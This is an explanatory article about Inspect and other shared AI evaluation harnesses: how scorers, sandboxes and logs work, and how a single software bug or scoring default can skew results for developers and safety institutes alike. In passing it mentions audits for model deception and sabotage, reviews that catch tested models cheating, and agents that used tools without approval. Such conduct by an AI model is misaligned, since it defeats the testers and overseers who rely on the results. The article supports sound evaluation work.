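# Shared open-source evaluation frameworks used by AI developers and safety institutes

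## What an evaluation harness does and who shares one

An evaluation harness, also called an evaluation framework, is software that tests an AI model. It loads the questions, calls the model, scores the answers and records the result. Companies that develop large language models use harnesses to test their models before release, and government institutes and nonprofit organisations use them to test the same models from outside. Several of these groups at first wrote their own harnesses, but a growing number now use Inspect, an open-source harness released in May 2024 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI.

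When two organisations run the same harness, a difference between their results is more likely to reflect a difference between the models. A bug that one organisation reports can be fixed for every user in the next update, and nobody has to build the same infrastructure twice. But much of the value of outside testing comes from checking what the developer found, and a fault in shared software can lead both sides to the same wrong answer. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. The extent of the risk depends on exactly what two organisations share, because "using Inspect" can mean several different things.

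A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for what counts as success. Cybench, for example, is a set of 40 hacking challenges in which a model must find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A benchmark must be written as code before a harness can run it, and a collection of benchmarks in this form is a task suite. The scorer is the code or model that grades the output of the model being tested. The scaffold is the program around a model that lets it act as an agent, working through a task in many steps instead of answering once. It consists of prompts, tools and a loop that keeps calling the model. People use these terms loosely. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a safety report on one of the company's models, uses "agent harness" to mean the scaffold. The harness and the scaffold are different pieces of software, and one harness can run many scaffolds.

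In internal testing, the developer's own staff test the model. They can do this throughout training and can switch off safeguards to see what the model can do without them. In external testing, another organisation, such as a safety institute, gets access to the model and runs tests it has chosen. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes both kinds. The company ran its own evaluations during training and reported most results for the final version. Third-party evaluators received an early snapshot, which they probed for harmful answers and audited for deception and scheming.

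xAI relied on third-party testing for one of its main safety conclusions about the older Grok 4, that the model's end-to-end hacking ability remained below a human professional's. xAI's own Cybench run, which used Inspect, gave a success rate of 43% without hints. xAI did not name the third party or its software, so readers of the model card cannot tell whether both findings rest on the same code. A test is external if an outside party runs it and picks the tasks, but that party may use the same software as the developer, and developers' safety reports can easily leave out whether it did.

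### One question, step by step

Inspect runs tests in units called tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide defines a task as a combination of a dataset of questions, a solver that produces an answer to each, and a scorer that grades the answers. An older edition of the guide gives a small example, a version of the Sally-Anne test from psychology, which checks whether somebody can work out what another person falsely believes.

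The dataset is a table in which each row, or sample, has an input (the text for the model) and a target (the right answer, or guidance for grading). In one sample, Hannah and Noah come onto a patio where a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for it, and the target is "pantry". Noah didn't see the move, so he would presumably still look in the bucket.

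Real benchmarks rarely come in this format. HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, stores the right answer as a number, so the Inspect version needs a short function that converts 0 to A, 1 to B and so on. In the UK AI Security Institute's current tutorial, Inspect then shuffles the options with a fixed random seed and changes the target letter to match. A mistake in this code would count right answers as wrong for everyone who runs the same task.

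The solver comes next. In the Hannah example, it is a chain of three ready-made steps. The first adds an instruction to reason step by step, the second sends the prompt to the model and collects the reply, and the third has the model criticise its reply and answer again. A tester who sends the same model only the question is, strictly speaking, running a different test. Inspect supports more than 20 model providers, whose formats for requests and replies differ, so the core of the harness translates between them.

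The scorer then grades the answer. The model may well answer with a paragraph about Hannah's state of mind, which a simple text comparison would handle poorly, so the example uses another model call to judge whether the answer agrees with "pantry". By default, the model under test grades its own answer, though a tester can name a different grader. For short, exact answers, Inspect has scorers that need less computation, such as one that only checks whether the target text appears in the answer.

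A scorer can also fail to grade the model's answer. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, it can raise an error, for instance because a connection failed or the scoring code has a bug, or it can mark the sample as unscored, for instance if the grading model's reply contained no readable grade. The denominator of the accuracy figure includes wrong answers but excludes scoring errors and unscored samples.

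The solver is different when the test measures what a model can do. In the tutorial's hacking example, the solver is react(), an agent included with Inspect. It runs a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and receives the result, repeating until the model submits an answer. The task provides one tool for shell commands and another for Python code, allows three submissions, and stops the run after 30 messages. The task author chose these limits, and a model that needed more than 30 messages would fail.

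Commands that an AI agent writes should run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and not on the tester's own machine. The sandbox here is a container made with Docker, a common tool. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect itself stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in at the model's request. When the model asks to list the files in a folder, for example, Inspect passes the command into the container, collects the output, adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. According to the institute's *Sandboxing* page, the tool's code runs in the main process of the evaluation, and only the work that needs isolating, such as the shell command, runs in the container. At the end, the scorer checks whether the flag appears in what the agent submitted.

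Models do not give the same answer every time, so testers often run each question several times. Inspect calls each pass through the dataset an epoch. By default, it averages each question's scores over the epochs, then computes the metrics, usually accuracy and a standard error, from those averages, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* page. Suppose a test has four questions and five epochs, and the model gets the questions right 3, 5, 0 and 4 times. The question scores are 0.6, 1, 0 and 0.8, so the accuracy, their mean, is 0.6. The standard error is the standard deviation of the four scores (0.43) divided by the square root of four, which is about 0.22. The calculation uses the number of questions, four, rather than the number of answers, twenty, because five tries at one question reveal little about how the model would do on other questions.

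The average is the default, but a task author can instead take the most common result for each question, which gives an accuracy of 0.75 for the same twenty answers. Counting only questions that the model got right all five times gives 0.25. Each of these measures is defensible, so a reader who sees "accuracy" in a report needs to know which one it refers to.

Finally, Inspect writes a log. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* page lists its contents: the task and model, the solvers and their settings, the number of tokens (the small units of text that models read and write), the overall results, and every sample with its input, output, target and score. The log also holds a transcript of each run's messages, tool calls and results. To save space, Inspect keeps the raw exchange with the model provider only for the first few calls and for calls that failed, unless the tester asks for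 all of them. Testers can later correct a grading mistake, and the log keeps the old score and can record who changed it and why. Someone else can therefore review a run if the organisation releases the log.

### Who uses Inspect, and for what

J.J. Allaire, who led the work on Inspect at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in *Case Study* (2024) that it was meant to be a technical base on which researchers, safety organisations, governments and developers could work together. The institute chose the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use, so that anybody could adopt the code. Later in 2024, Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* counted more than 50 contributors, including other safety institutes and frontier labs. By 18 June 2026, when the institute published *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, there were more than 240.

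However, code contributions from an organisation's staff are weak evidence that the organisation uses a framework. A lab engineer may submit a fix for a side project while the company runs its official safety tests on other software. Several organisations have made statements about their own testing, which are better evidence.

Apollo Research, an evaluator known for its tests of deception and scheming, announced in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* on 13 November 2024 that it would retire its in-house framework and build all new evaluations on Inspect. It made the decision after a three-month trial, in part to avoid duplicating effort. By then it had run tens of thousands of samples on its own code, and it expected that moving its existing tests to Inspect might take weeks.

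The US government's counterpart to the UK institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes Inspect as the framework CAISI uses to run evaluations. CAISI also built a system on top of Inspect that uses several AI models to read transcripts and flag runs where the tested model cheated.

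METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents work on their own, followed in January 2026. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model completes tasks of that length about half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* announced new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks and a move to Inspect from Vivaria, the harness METR had written in 2023. METR ran some models on both, so the move provides a rare natural comparison of the two harnesses. In the institute's post of June 2026, METR's Mischa Spiegelmock called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations and said METR had built its own cloud platform on top of it.

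The UK AI Security Institute adds that other, unnamed government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing tools. It also directly helped CAISI, METR and Apollo adopt the sandboxes. Including the UK institute, at least four external testers of frontier models therefore use the same core library.

Among the developers, xAI has been the most direct, naming Inspect as the harness for Grok 4's Cybench test in August 2025. Eight months later, in the card for Grok 4.20, xAI reported a Cybench score of 53% beside Grok 4's 43% but did not name a harness. Most of the ten-point rise may well come from a better model, but a change of harness or scaffold between the two runs could also have affected the score, and that can't be ruled out from the card.

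Anthropic uses Inspect through Petri, an open-source tool for testing how models behave. In Petri, one model, the auditor, acts out scenarios with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcripts for misconduct such as deception or help with harmful requests. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder reported at the launch that Anthropic had built Petri on Inspect, so the company's behavioural audits depend on Inspect. This does not show which software Anthropic uses to test for dangerous capabilities.

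Anthropic and xAI, two competing developers, and the UK institute otherwise test separately, but all three look for misbehaviour with Petri or a tool built from it. According to Anthropic, the institute has made Petri a major part of how it checks whether models tend to sabotage AI research. xAI built its internal auditing tool from Petri 2.0. The three do not necessarily run the same scenarios. xAI wrote its own starting scenarios by hand, and it may have changed much else in its version.

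The overlap can also be harder to see. LightEval, a harness from Hugging Face, which hosts the largest public collection of open models, appears to be an alternative to Inspect, but its developers have added Inspect as a backend, the part that runs the tests. The code change, lighteval's *Adds inspectai (#1022)*, gives the motive as "offloading backend implementation and maintenance", along with better logs and easier addition of tasks. It first covered a few benchmarks, including GPQA (hard science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and the developers intended to add all the others. Someone who checks an Inspect result by repeating the test in LightEval with this backend is therefore running the same core library again.

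### Who maintains the code

The UK institute and Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, develop the core library together. Allaire, who started Inspect at the institute, is a founder of Meridian. Development is moving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* dates version 0.3.287 to 31 October 2026 and lists its new features and bug fixes.

Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains Inspect Evals, the largest task suite for Inspect. The suite offers ready-made versions of well-known benchmarks, including Cybench. The institute launched it in 2024 with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute, and is still listed as author on the project page for the release of 23 November 2026, UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026). Only contributors approved beforehand can submit code, but anyone else can report a problem and upload logs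 that demonstrate it. Earlier, when a team at Arcadia Impact ran the project, its maintainers asked for $50,000 on the funding site Manifund to keep it going until they found more varied sources of money. They wrote in the appeal that the UK institute, METR, the research organisation RAND and CAISI all relied on the code.

Meridian also wrote Scout, a transcript search tool that it describes in *Transcript Analysis for AI Agents*, and has taken over Petri. Anthropic handed Petri over so that the tool would be independent of any AI lab and its results would be seen as neutral. The handover helps with that, but it also means that one nonprofit is now involved in the core library, a main tool for reading transcripts and a common tool for behavioural audits. Sandbox development is spread across more organisations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Extensions* page lists separate packages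 from the institute, Meridian and the Vector Institute for different kinds of computing environment.

### Four degrees of sharing

Two organisations that both use Inspect may share only the core library, or they may also share the task code, the default agent, or the tools for reading logs. Which users a fault affects depends on which of these components it is in.

The core library calls models, handles tool calls, averages over epochs and writes logs. METR and CAISI both depend on it, so an error in how it passes on tool calls could distort both organizations' results. An error in a public benchmark in Inspect Evals need not affect METR's time horizons, which come from tasks that METR assembled and checks itself. The November release of Inspect Evals works with core version 0.3.285 or newer, so two testers with identical task code can still be running different releases of the core library,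 with different bugs.

Sharing task code goes further, because a tester who takes a benchmark from Inspect Evals also takes its data conversion, prompts and choice of scorer, and needs the core library to run it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* page lists these tasks alongside others from Inspect Harbor, a Meridian package that lets Inspect run tasks from a separate framework called Harbor. One of the Harbor tasks is Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. Two testers could share the code for such a task without sharing a harness, if one ran it in Harbor and the other in Inspect. xAI ran Cybench on Inspect but did not say whether it used the version in Inspect Evals or wrote its own.

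Testers also choose the agent separately. The default is react(), but Inspect can also run outside agents, such as the coding programs Claude Code and Codex CLI, and a developer can plug in a scaffold that it has tuned to its own model. Two testers could therefore run the same Cybench code on the same core library and still give the model quite different help. Conversely, an institute that writes all its own secret tasks but keeps react() will share any weakness of that agent with every other tester who keeps it.

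Groups can use the same logs without using the same tools to read them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, provides functions that load Inspect logs into Docent, its own program for studying agent transcripts. A group that uses these functions depends on Inspect to record the logs but doesn't depend on Scout to analyze them. CAISI is in a similar position because it wrote its own review system for cheating. If a fault in Scout hid certain tool calls, CAISI's reviewers could still catch them, but neither tool could recover calls that Inspect had never recorded.

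## How a software defect reaches every user of the same harness

A defect in a harness often begins as one programmer's small mistake. Suppose a contributor rewrites the code that grades short answers. The new code works on every example the contributor tries, but it rejects correct answers that contain a percentage sign. The maintainers accept the change and release a new version. Developers, institutes and nonprofits install it, run their tests, and get scores that are too low on any benchmark with percentages in its answers. Running the tests again gives them the same wrong scores.

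Suppose a developer and a safety institute both use this version for a test of 200 questions. The model answers 120 correctly (60%), but the scorer marks 20 of those answers wrong. Both organisations therefore report 50%, and their results seem to confirm each other. If the institute had graded the answers with separate code, it would have reported 60%, and the ten-point gap would have given both organisations a reason to look for the cause.

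Testers have good reasons to install new versions quickly. According to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog, Inspect added support for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 14 October. Anyone testing such a model soon after its launch will probably want the release that supports it. A tester who only wants the latest benchmarks from Inspect Evals may also have to install a newer version of Inspect.

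### Visible and silent faults

Some faults stop a test run. Until a fix on 21 October, for example, Inspect could not call Anthropic's models through version 2.0 of Anthropic's software package, and users saw an error message instead of results. A fault like this wastes time, but it doesn't produce a wrong score that a tester could publish.

A silent fault lets a run finish with a wrong result and no error message. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) describes one in a 3,700-line harness that Gilda and Gilda built to compare AI agents on machine-learning research tasks. The harness was written partly in Python and partly in Go. A default value in one part hid the verdict that the other had computed, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success. Gilda and Gilda missed the fault in their automated tests and when they inspected the output, and found it only by examining the harness's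 database. They had written the code for their own use, so avoiding shared software does not protect an organisation from silent faults.

Repeating a measurement with the same tool does not protect testers against a fault in that tool. For example, *MuninAI* (2026), which presents a research assistant that answers questions from a group's own documents, compared how faithful the answers were to their sources under two conditions and found almost no difference (between 0.010 and 0.023). The result was the same with two language models and in three runs. But the code that collected the data used an outdated list of search tools, so it missed what two newer stages of the system had retrieved. With the complete list, the difference was 0.258 for one model and 0.336 for the other.

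A silent fault can also be in the software underneath the harness. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two programs that many organisations use to run open models. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked normal but scored worse on standard benchmarks. Two testers with different harnesses could share such a fault if both ran the model with vLLM.

Whether testers notice a fault depends partly on how believable the score looks. Until early September 2026, Inspect's pattern() scorer, which searches an answer for a given text pattern, marked every answer wrong if the pattern did not specify which part to extract. Most testers will be suspicious if a strong model scores zero on an easy test, but not if it scores 71% instead of 75%.

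### What users of 57 harnesses reported

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) examines how often harnesses go wrong and where. It covers 57 open-source harnesses, including Inspect and LightEval, that had at least 500 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub and some activity in the past year. The dataset contains all 19,638 issues filed for them by 6 January 2026. GitHub issues include feature requests and questions as well as bug reports.

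Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 377 issues by hand. The team adjusted the instructions for a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, until its labels closely matched their own, and then used it to label the rest. In total, 16,560 issues concerned running evaluations, and the model assigned each of these to a stage of the work and a root cause.

Algorithmic errors, in which the code runs but computes a wrong result, made up 8.3% of the 16,560 issues, or about 1,370. Missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on inputs or outputs (17.2%) were all more common. Excluding missing features and poor documentation, which are not defects in the ordinary sense, algorithmic errors account for about 15% of the remaining issues.

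Of the algorithmic errors, 54.3% occurred in the assessment stage, where the harness grades answers and combines the grades into a score. Most of these involved grading individual answers. Algorithmic errors were also the leading cause of issues in that stage, accounting for 25.9% of them, compared with 0.9% of issues about installation and login details. These errors were most common in specialised tools that test one ability, such as retrieval or code correctness. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because few other implementations of these scorers exist to check them against.

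One of several silent errors the study describes affected ROUGE-L, a measure of how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary, where 1 is the maximum. Because of a bug in the calculation, LM Eval, a widely used harness, reported scores near 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on every summarisation task in the LongBench benchmark. A user discovered the bug by comparing the scores with those in a published paper.

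The second case, also in LM Eval, involved BBQ, a test of social bias. Many BBQ questions do not give enough information to answer, so the right choice is some version of "unknown". The code assumed that these "unknown" answers were always in certain positions in a list. When somebody ran the task on a dataset with a different distribution of answers, the code misclassified more than 8,000 of them. The code did not check the assumption, so the run finished normally.

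The third was in Evaluate, a library from Hugging Face, and its mean_iou metric. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a region that a model marks in an image matches the true region. It divides the correctly marked pixels by all the pixels in either region:

IoU = true positives / (true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The code left out false positives, the pixels a model marked by mistake, so it calculated recall instead of intersection over union (IoU). Recall is the share of the true region that the model found. Suppose an object covers 50 pixels and a model marks 100, including all 50 correct ones. The IoU is 50/100, or 0.5, but the recall is 50/50, or 1. A model could therefore improve its score by marking more of the image. A user found the error by checking the output against a reference implementation.

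The study counts issues without weighing their severity, so a typo in a manual counts as much as a scorer that corrupts every result. The counts may also reflect popularity, since popular projects attract more reports. Classifying root causes also involved judgement, and the two researchers initially agreed on only 78% of them in their sample.

An issue tracker contains only faults that somebody noticed, so the true share of scoring errors could be higher than 8.3%, and these data don't show by how much. The same problem affects older research such as *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), which covered two popular machine-learning libraries and included only bugs that the developers had confirmed and fixed.

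Few of the harnesses have features that might alert a tester to a suspicious score. Only 13 of the 57 (22.8%) estimate the uncertainty of a score, and only five (8.8%) warn the user when a score drops from one run to the next. Inspect reports a standard error, but this wouldn't reveal a scoring bug, because it reflects only the variation between questions. In the example with 200 questions and a false score of 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points. Two standard errors on either side give a range from 43% to 57%, which excludes the true score of 60%. A warning about falling scores would be more useful, but only if the model had earlier results to compare and the bug was introduced after them.

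### Scoring defects that Inspect fixed in autumn 2026

Inspect, the harness that several safety institutes and developers share, records such defects in its changelog. The project released 14 versions in October 2026 alone. An entry usually describes the fault and gives the date of the fix, but not when the fault first appeared or which benchmarks it affected. Readers therefore have to infer the likely effect on scores from the description.

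Before a fix on 6 October, two scorers, exact() and f1(), gave a perfect score when normalising the target (putting it into a standard form) left it empty. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.scorer* page, exact() normalises both the answer and the target, then checks whether they are the same. The f1() scorer gives partial credit for overlapping words.

A target answer could easily become empty during scoring. A common way to normalise text is to convert it to lower case and remove punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", which would leave nothing of a target that is just a punctuation mark or the letter A. If four targets in a test of 200 questions became empty and any answer to them counted as correct, a model that could not answer any of the four would gain two percentage points, while a model that could answer all of them would gain nothing. The fault would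 therefore make weak and strong models look more alike.

An earlier fix, on 25 September, changed how f1() treats repeated words. The score combines precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the target) with recall (the share of the target's words that are in the answer):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The old code ignored repeated words. If the target was "New York New York" and the model answered "New York", precision, recall and the score were all 1. The new code counts all four words in the target, and the answer matches only two of them, so recall falls to 0.5 and the score to 0.67. Scores can also rise. For the target "very very cold", the answer "very very wet" used to score 0.5 and now scores 0.67. The new version matches the standard definition, but a tester who compares a score from August with one from October is comparing two different measures.

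Another fix on 6 October concerned simultaneous requests to open models that Inspect runs through its Hugging Face connection. Requests for different models or settings could all run with the model and settings of the first request. Somebody comparing two models might therefore have received answers from only one of them and concluded that they were equally good. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* page lists Hugging Face as one of several ways to run open models locally, separately from the connections to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer testing its own model through its own service would therefore not have met this bug, but an institute testing open models could have.

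A related defect, fixed on 29 September, could affect any provider. When a tester ran one task on several models and let each model grade its own answers, Inspect could use the wrong model as the grader. A lenient grader would then have raised another model's score.

Faults in a framework's connection to a model are hard to recognise because the companies that host models cause similar faults. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports tests of several open models through different hosting companies. Some hosts cut answers short. In one case, the setting for how long a model should reason did not reach the host, so the model performed equally well at all three levels. Epoch AI considers hosting problems the biggest source of evaluation errors, but adds that tools such as Inspect, which offer one interface to many models, can introduce bugs too. A tester who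 sees a strange answer may well blame the host first, even when the tool is at fault.

The change of 9 October affected tests that combine text with images. Three of Inspect's ready-made prompt steps, including the one for multiple-choice questions, had moved the text after the images even if the test's author had put it first. Inspect now keeps the author's order. Either order can be a reasonable test, and nobody can predict which gives a higher score for a particular model. According to the changelog, users' baselines "may shift on rerun". Before the fix, testers who ran the same task on Inspect could compare their results with each other's, but not with results from any harness that kept the original order.

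On 31 October, Inspect began to reject multiple-choice questions with a blank option, because blanks could shift the answer letters. Suppose the options are Paris, a blank, Rome and Madrid, and the target is D, Madrid. If the prompt leaves out the blank, Madrid becomes option C, and the scorer marks a model wrong for correctly answering C. Nearly every model would lose points, and the better models would lose the most. Inspect now raises an error instead, so the tester finds the problem before getting a score.

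Several other recent fixes make silent faults visible. Since 16 September, for instance, Inspect has raised an error for a multiple-choice question with no options, which it previously marked as answered incorrectly. Its mathematics scorer now raises an error if it can't read the reference answer, instead of leaving the question out of the results.

The 31 October release also fixed a fault that cut off long answers from Google's Gemini models at the output limit for a single request. A model that reasoned at length could hit the limit before stating its conclusion, leaving the scorer with no answer to grade. This would mostly affect questions that need long reasoning, which are often the hardest. It would also affect only Gemini, making comparisons with other companies' models unfair even though every model ran on the same harness.

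The way a model formats its answers can also affect its score. Until 16 September, Inspect marked a multiple-choice answer wrong if the model put the letter in bold or in mathematical notation. A model that usually wrote its answers in bold would have scored lower than an equally able model that didn't.

A bug that affects only some models can substantially change a study's results. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a bug in its research code that added a second start marker to the prompts of three out of ten open models. The authors found it during a late audit. Fixing it reduced the main effect they were measuring from 0.079 to 0.044 for one of the three, Mistral 7B, and they had to withdraw part of another claim.

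It also matters whether an error raises or lowers scores. In a test for dangerous abilities, a score that is too low can make an unsafe model look safe to release. The Gemini cut-off and the problem with bold letters both lowered scores. A score that is too high, as with the empty targets, would more likely lead to unnecessary precautions. These effects are reversed in a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, where a score that is too high can make an unsafe model look safe.

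### No known case of an altered published result

No organisation appears to have publicly corrected a result because of a defect in Inspect. The faults may rarely have affected real benchmarks, since few datasets contain blank options or targets that vanish. Testers may also have noticed the odd scores before publishing them, or nobody may have gone back to check.

The closest thing to a public check comes from Epoch AI, which runs its own benchmark tests on Inspect. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which covers a test of real programming problems, has a dated list of changes. On 13 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded Inspect and noted that it did not expect this to affect scores, but the entry mentions no repeat run to confirm it. On the same day, it fixed a bug in how it counted the text that Google's models produce while reasoning, which it said did not apply to any model it had already tested.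 Few organisations publish records this detailed, and without them outsiders would not know when an upgrade might have changed a result.

METR corrected published results because of an error in its own statistics, not in Inspect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the error, which was in regularisation, a technique that keeps a statistical model's estimates from becoming extreme. The correction reduced the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so an estimate of ten hours could fall to eight. It affected older models less, so it also changed the apparent speed of progress. Evidently, a plausible error can go unnoticed in closely watched figures until someone re-examines the method.

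To check whether one of Inspect's defects affected an old result, a tester needs the version number, the name of the scorer and the data. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, Inspect's logs record the versions of both Inspect and Inspect Evals, and testers can install an older version to repeat a run. Anyone with the logs can therefore find the runs that used a faulty version. Inspect Evals also gives its tasks version numbers to show when results stop being comparable.

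Outsiders often don't have the logs. Epoch AI publishes them for most of its tests and plans to record the exact code revision behind each run, but for FrontierMath, its difficult mathematics test, it publishes logs for only the ten public questions. Safety institutes that keep their tasks secret also have a reason to withhold logs, since logs can reveal the tasks. Repeating the test may not be possible either. When METR moved to Inspect, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

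### Whether many users make a harness safer

The best argument for sharing a harness is that many users find a fault sooner than one would, because they run it on more kinds of data and with more models, and more people might notice something odd. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, counted about 1.9 million downloads of Inspect in one month. Automated systems probably made most of these downloads, so the number of people using Inspect is much smaller, but it is still far larger than the staff of any one evaluator.

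A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this benefit could be. Suppose 50 organisations share a harness with one hidden fault, and each has a 2% chance of noticing it each month. One organisation alone would take 50 months on average to notice it. The chance that at least one of the 50 notices in a month is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, so the fault would last about a month and a half on average. In total, the organisations would spend about 80 months working with wrong scores. If each had written its own harness, with its own fault of this kind, the total would be 2,500 months.

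By this measure, sharing greatly reduces the amount of error. But during that month and a half, all 50 organisations are wrong in the same way, so an outside test can't correct the developer's result. With separate harnesses, each organisation is wrong for longer, but two of them would rarely make the same error about the same model.

The calculation also depends heavily on how easy the fault is to notice. If the wrong score is plausible enough that each organisation has only a 0.01% chance of noticing it in a month, all 50 together have a chance of about 0.5%, and the fault lasts almost 17 years on average. The organisations' chances are also not fully independent, because fifty testers who run the same Inspect Evals benchmark on the same model all see the same believable score. A user with unusual data, such as a dataset with blank options, is more likely to discover a fault than another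 user who runs the standard test.

Inspect's developers can quickly repair a fault that people notice. On 2 September they closed a loophole that let AI agents use certain tools without approval, but the stricter check also blocked some legitimate tool calls, which users would have seen as failures. The developers added a temporary repair on 17 September and a more careful version of the check on 25 September. A fix can therefore introduce a new fault, which then reaches everyone who upgrades.

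Organisations also upgrade at different times, so a new fault doesn't reach all of them at once. If a developer installs a release with a new scoring bug while an institute stays on the previous version, a difference between their results could expose the bug. An older bug would be in both versions, so comparing the results wouldn't reveal it. Mixed versions can also cause confusion after a fix, because two organisations may get different scores for the same model when only one has the corrected scorer.

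People sometimes find plausible-looking errors by reading the model's outputs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect measured safety, describes a bug in the code that extracted a model's multiple-choice answer. When the model wrote a long reply, the code could mistake the word "I" for an answer letter. The authors checked whether their findings held up under many different ways of analysing the data, but this check did not detect the bug. They found it when they compared pairs of raw outputs. While reading, they also discovered that another part of the code had left the answer options out of the prompts for BBQ. Neither bug affected the study's main results, which came from separate code that put the options in the prompt and accepted only letters that were among them.

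## How built-in scoring rules shape results

A scorer without bugs can still push many scores in the same direction, because its author had to decide what counts as a wrong answer. Suppose a model refuses a question about making a toxin. It may not know the answer, or it may know and decline to give it. The scorer has to record a result in either case, and two organisations that use the same harness with its default settings will record the same one. Their results will agree even if the default doesn't suit what they want to measure.

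### What counts in the average

The UK AI Security Institute's scoring policy uses four samples to illustrate how Inspect leaves scoring errors and unscored samples out of the accuracy:

| Sample | What happened | Counts in accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model answered correctly | Yes, as 1 |
| 2 | The model answered incorrectly | Yes, as 0 |
| 3 | The scorer raised an error | No |
| 4 | The grading model's reply contained no readable grade | No |

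The accuracy is 1/2, although only one of the four samples earned a point. A tester gets this figure only by setting Inspect to continue after errors, since by default a run stops at the first error.

The result can differ if sample 3 hit an error earlier, while the model was still working on it. Inspect has an option to grade whatever the model had produced by then. If that partial work is wrong, the sample counts as 0 and the accuracy falls to 1/3. Leaving the sample out seems fair after a network failure, which is unrelated to the model's ability, but a zero is easier to defend if the agent crashed its own sandbox, for instance by filling the disk.

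Inspect handles unreadable output differently depending on which model wrote it. If the tested model doesn't follow the requested format and the scorer can't find an answer, Inspect counts the answer as wrong. If the grading model's reply is unreadable, Inspect leaves the sample unscored and does not query the grading model again. This is sensible because following instructions is part of most tasks, while the tested model is not responsible for the grading model's failures.

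Leaving samples out can still distort the average if they differ from the rest. In a hypothetical case, a model gives correct and dangerous answers to 50 of 100 questions, and the grading model refuses to assess 20 of those answers. A refusal contains no grade, so the 20 samples are dropped and the accuracy is 30/80, or 37.5%, instead of 50%. A reader could find the number of unscored samples in the log, but could not tell from the accuracy alone that 20 dangerous answers were missing.

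Inspect's count of unscored samples is incomplete. According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, a scorer can return nothing for a sample outside its scope, such as an essay question in a coding test, and Inspect does not include that sample in the count.

### Refusals in tests of dangerous capabilities

Inspect has one label for a wrong or unusable answer and another, NOANSWER, for an empty reply or a refusal that the scorer detects. Both are worth zero by default and stay in the denominator.

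Suppose a test of dangerous capabilities gives a model 100 tasks, and the model solves 40, fails 30 and refuses 30. If refusals count as failures, the model scores 40/100, or 40%. If the tester leaves them out, it scores 40/70, or 57%. A developer that had promised stronger safeguards at 50% would need them only under the second rule.

Which figure is better depends on what the test is for. If it is meant to show what an ordinary user can get from the model today, a refusal is a failure to help, and 40% is about right. A test of dangerous capabilities is usually meant to measure what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. A refusal is little evidence of this, since the model might have solved all 30 of the refused tasks or none, so its true ability could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The 57% figure assumes that it would have solved them at the same rate as the others,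 which may be wrong if the tasks that look most dangerous are also the hardest.

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how UK AISI researchers reviewed 6,390 transcripts of AI agents at work and found that refusals were among the problems with the quality of the institute's own tests.

A company's own filters can also affect scores, because a blocked request can reach Inspect as an error instead of an answer. According to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog, some safety refusals from xAI's Grok models made the whole sample fail until a release on 25 September 2026. OpenAI's responses under its policy on biological risks did the same until 1 October. Inspect now records both as answers stopped by a content filter. It leaves failed samples out of the average but scores stopped answers, normally as zero. If all 30 refusals in the invented example were of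 this kind, and the tester had allowed the run to continue after errors, upgrading Inspect would lower the score from 57% to 40% with no change in the model.

When Inspect averages a question's scores over repeated attempts, it converts the NOANSWER label, which marks refusals, to 0, the same value as a wrong answer. A question that the model solved twice and refused three times gets 0.4, and so does one that it solved twice and got wrong three times. A tester who looks only at the averaged scores therefore can't tell refusals from wrong answers.

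Unreadable grades can disappear from the results in the same way. If a model attempts a question twice, and one attempt is correct but the grader's reply to the other is unreadable, the average is 1.0 and Inspect reports one scored sample and no unscored ones.

The log still contains this information because it keeps the score for each attempt. Inspect also has a metric, described on the UK AI Security Institute's metrics page, that reports how often each label occurred across the separate attempts, but testers have to request it. Older logs contain less information because several of the standard scorers began recording whether a model gave no response only in September 2026, when some of them also began recording whether it used the wrong format. These additions did not change the scores.

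### Finding the answer in the text

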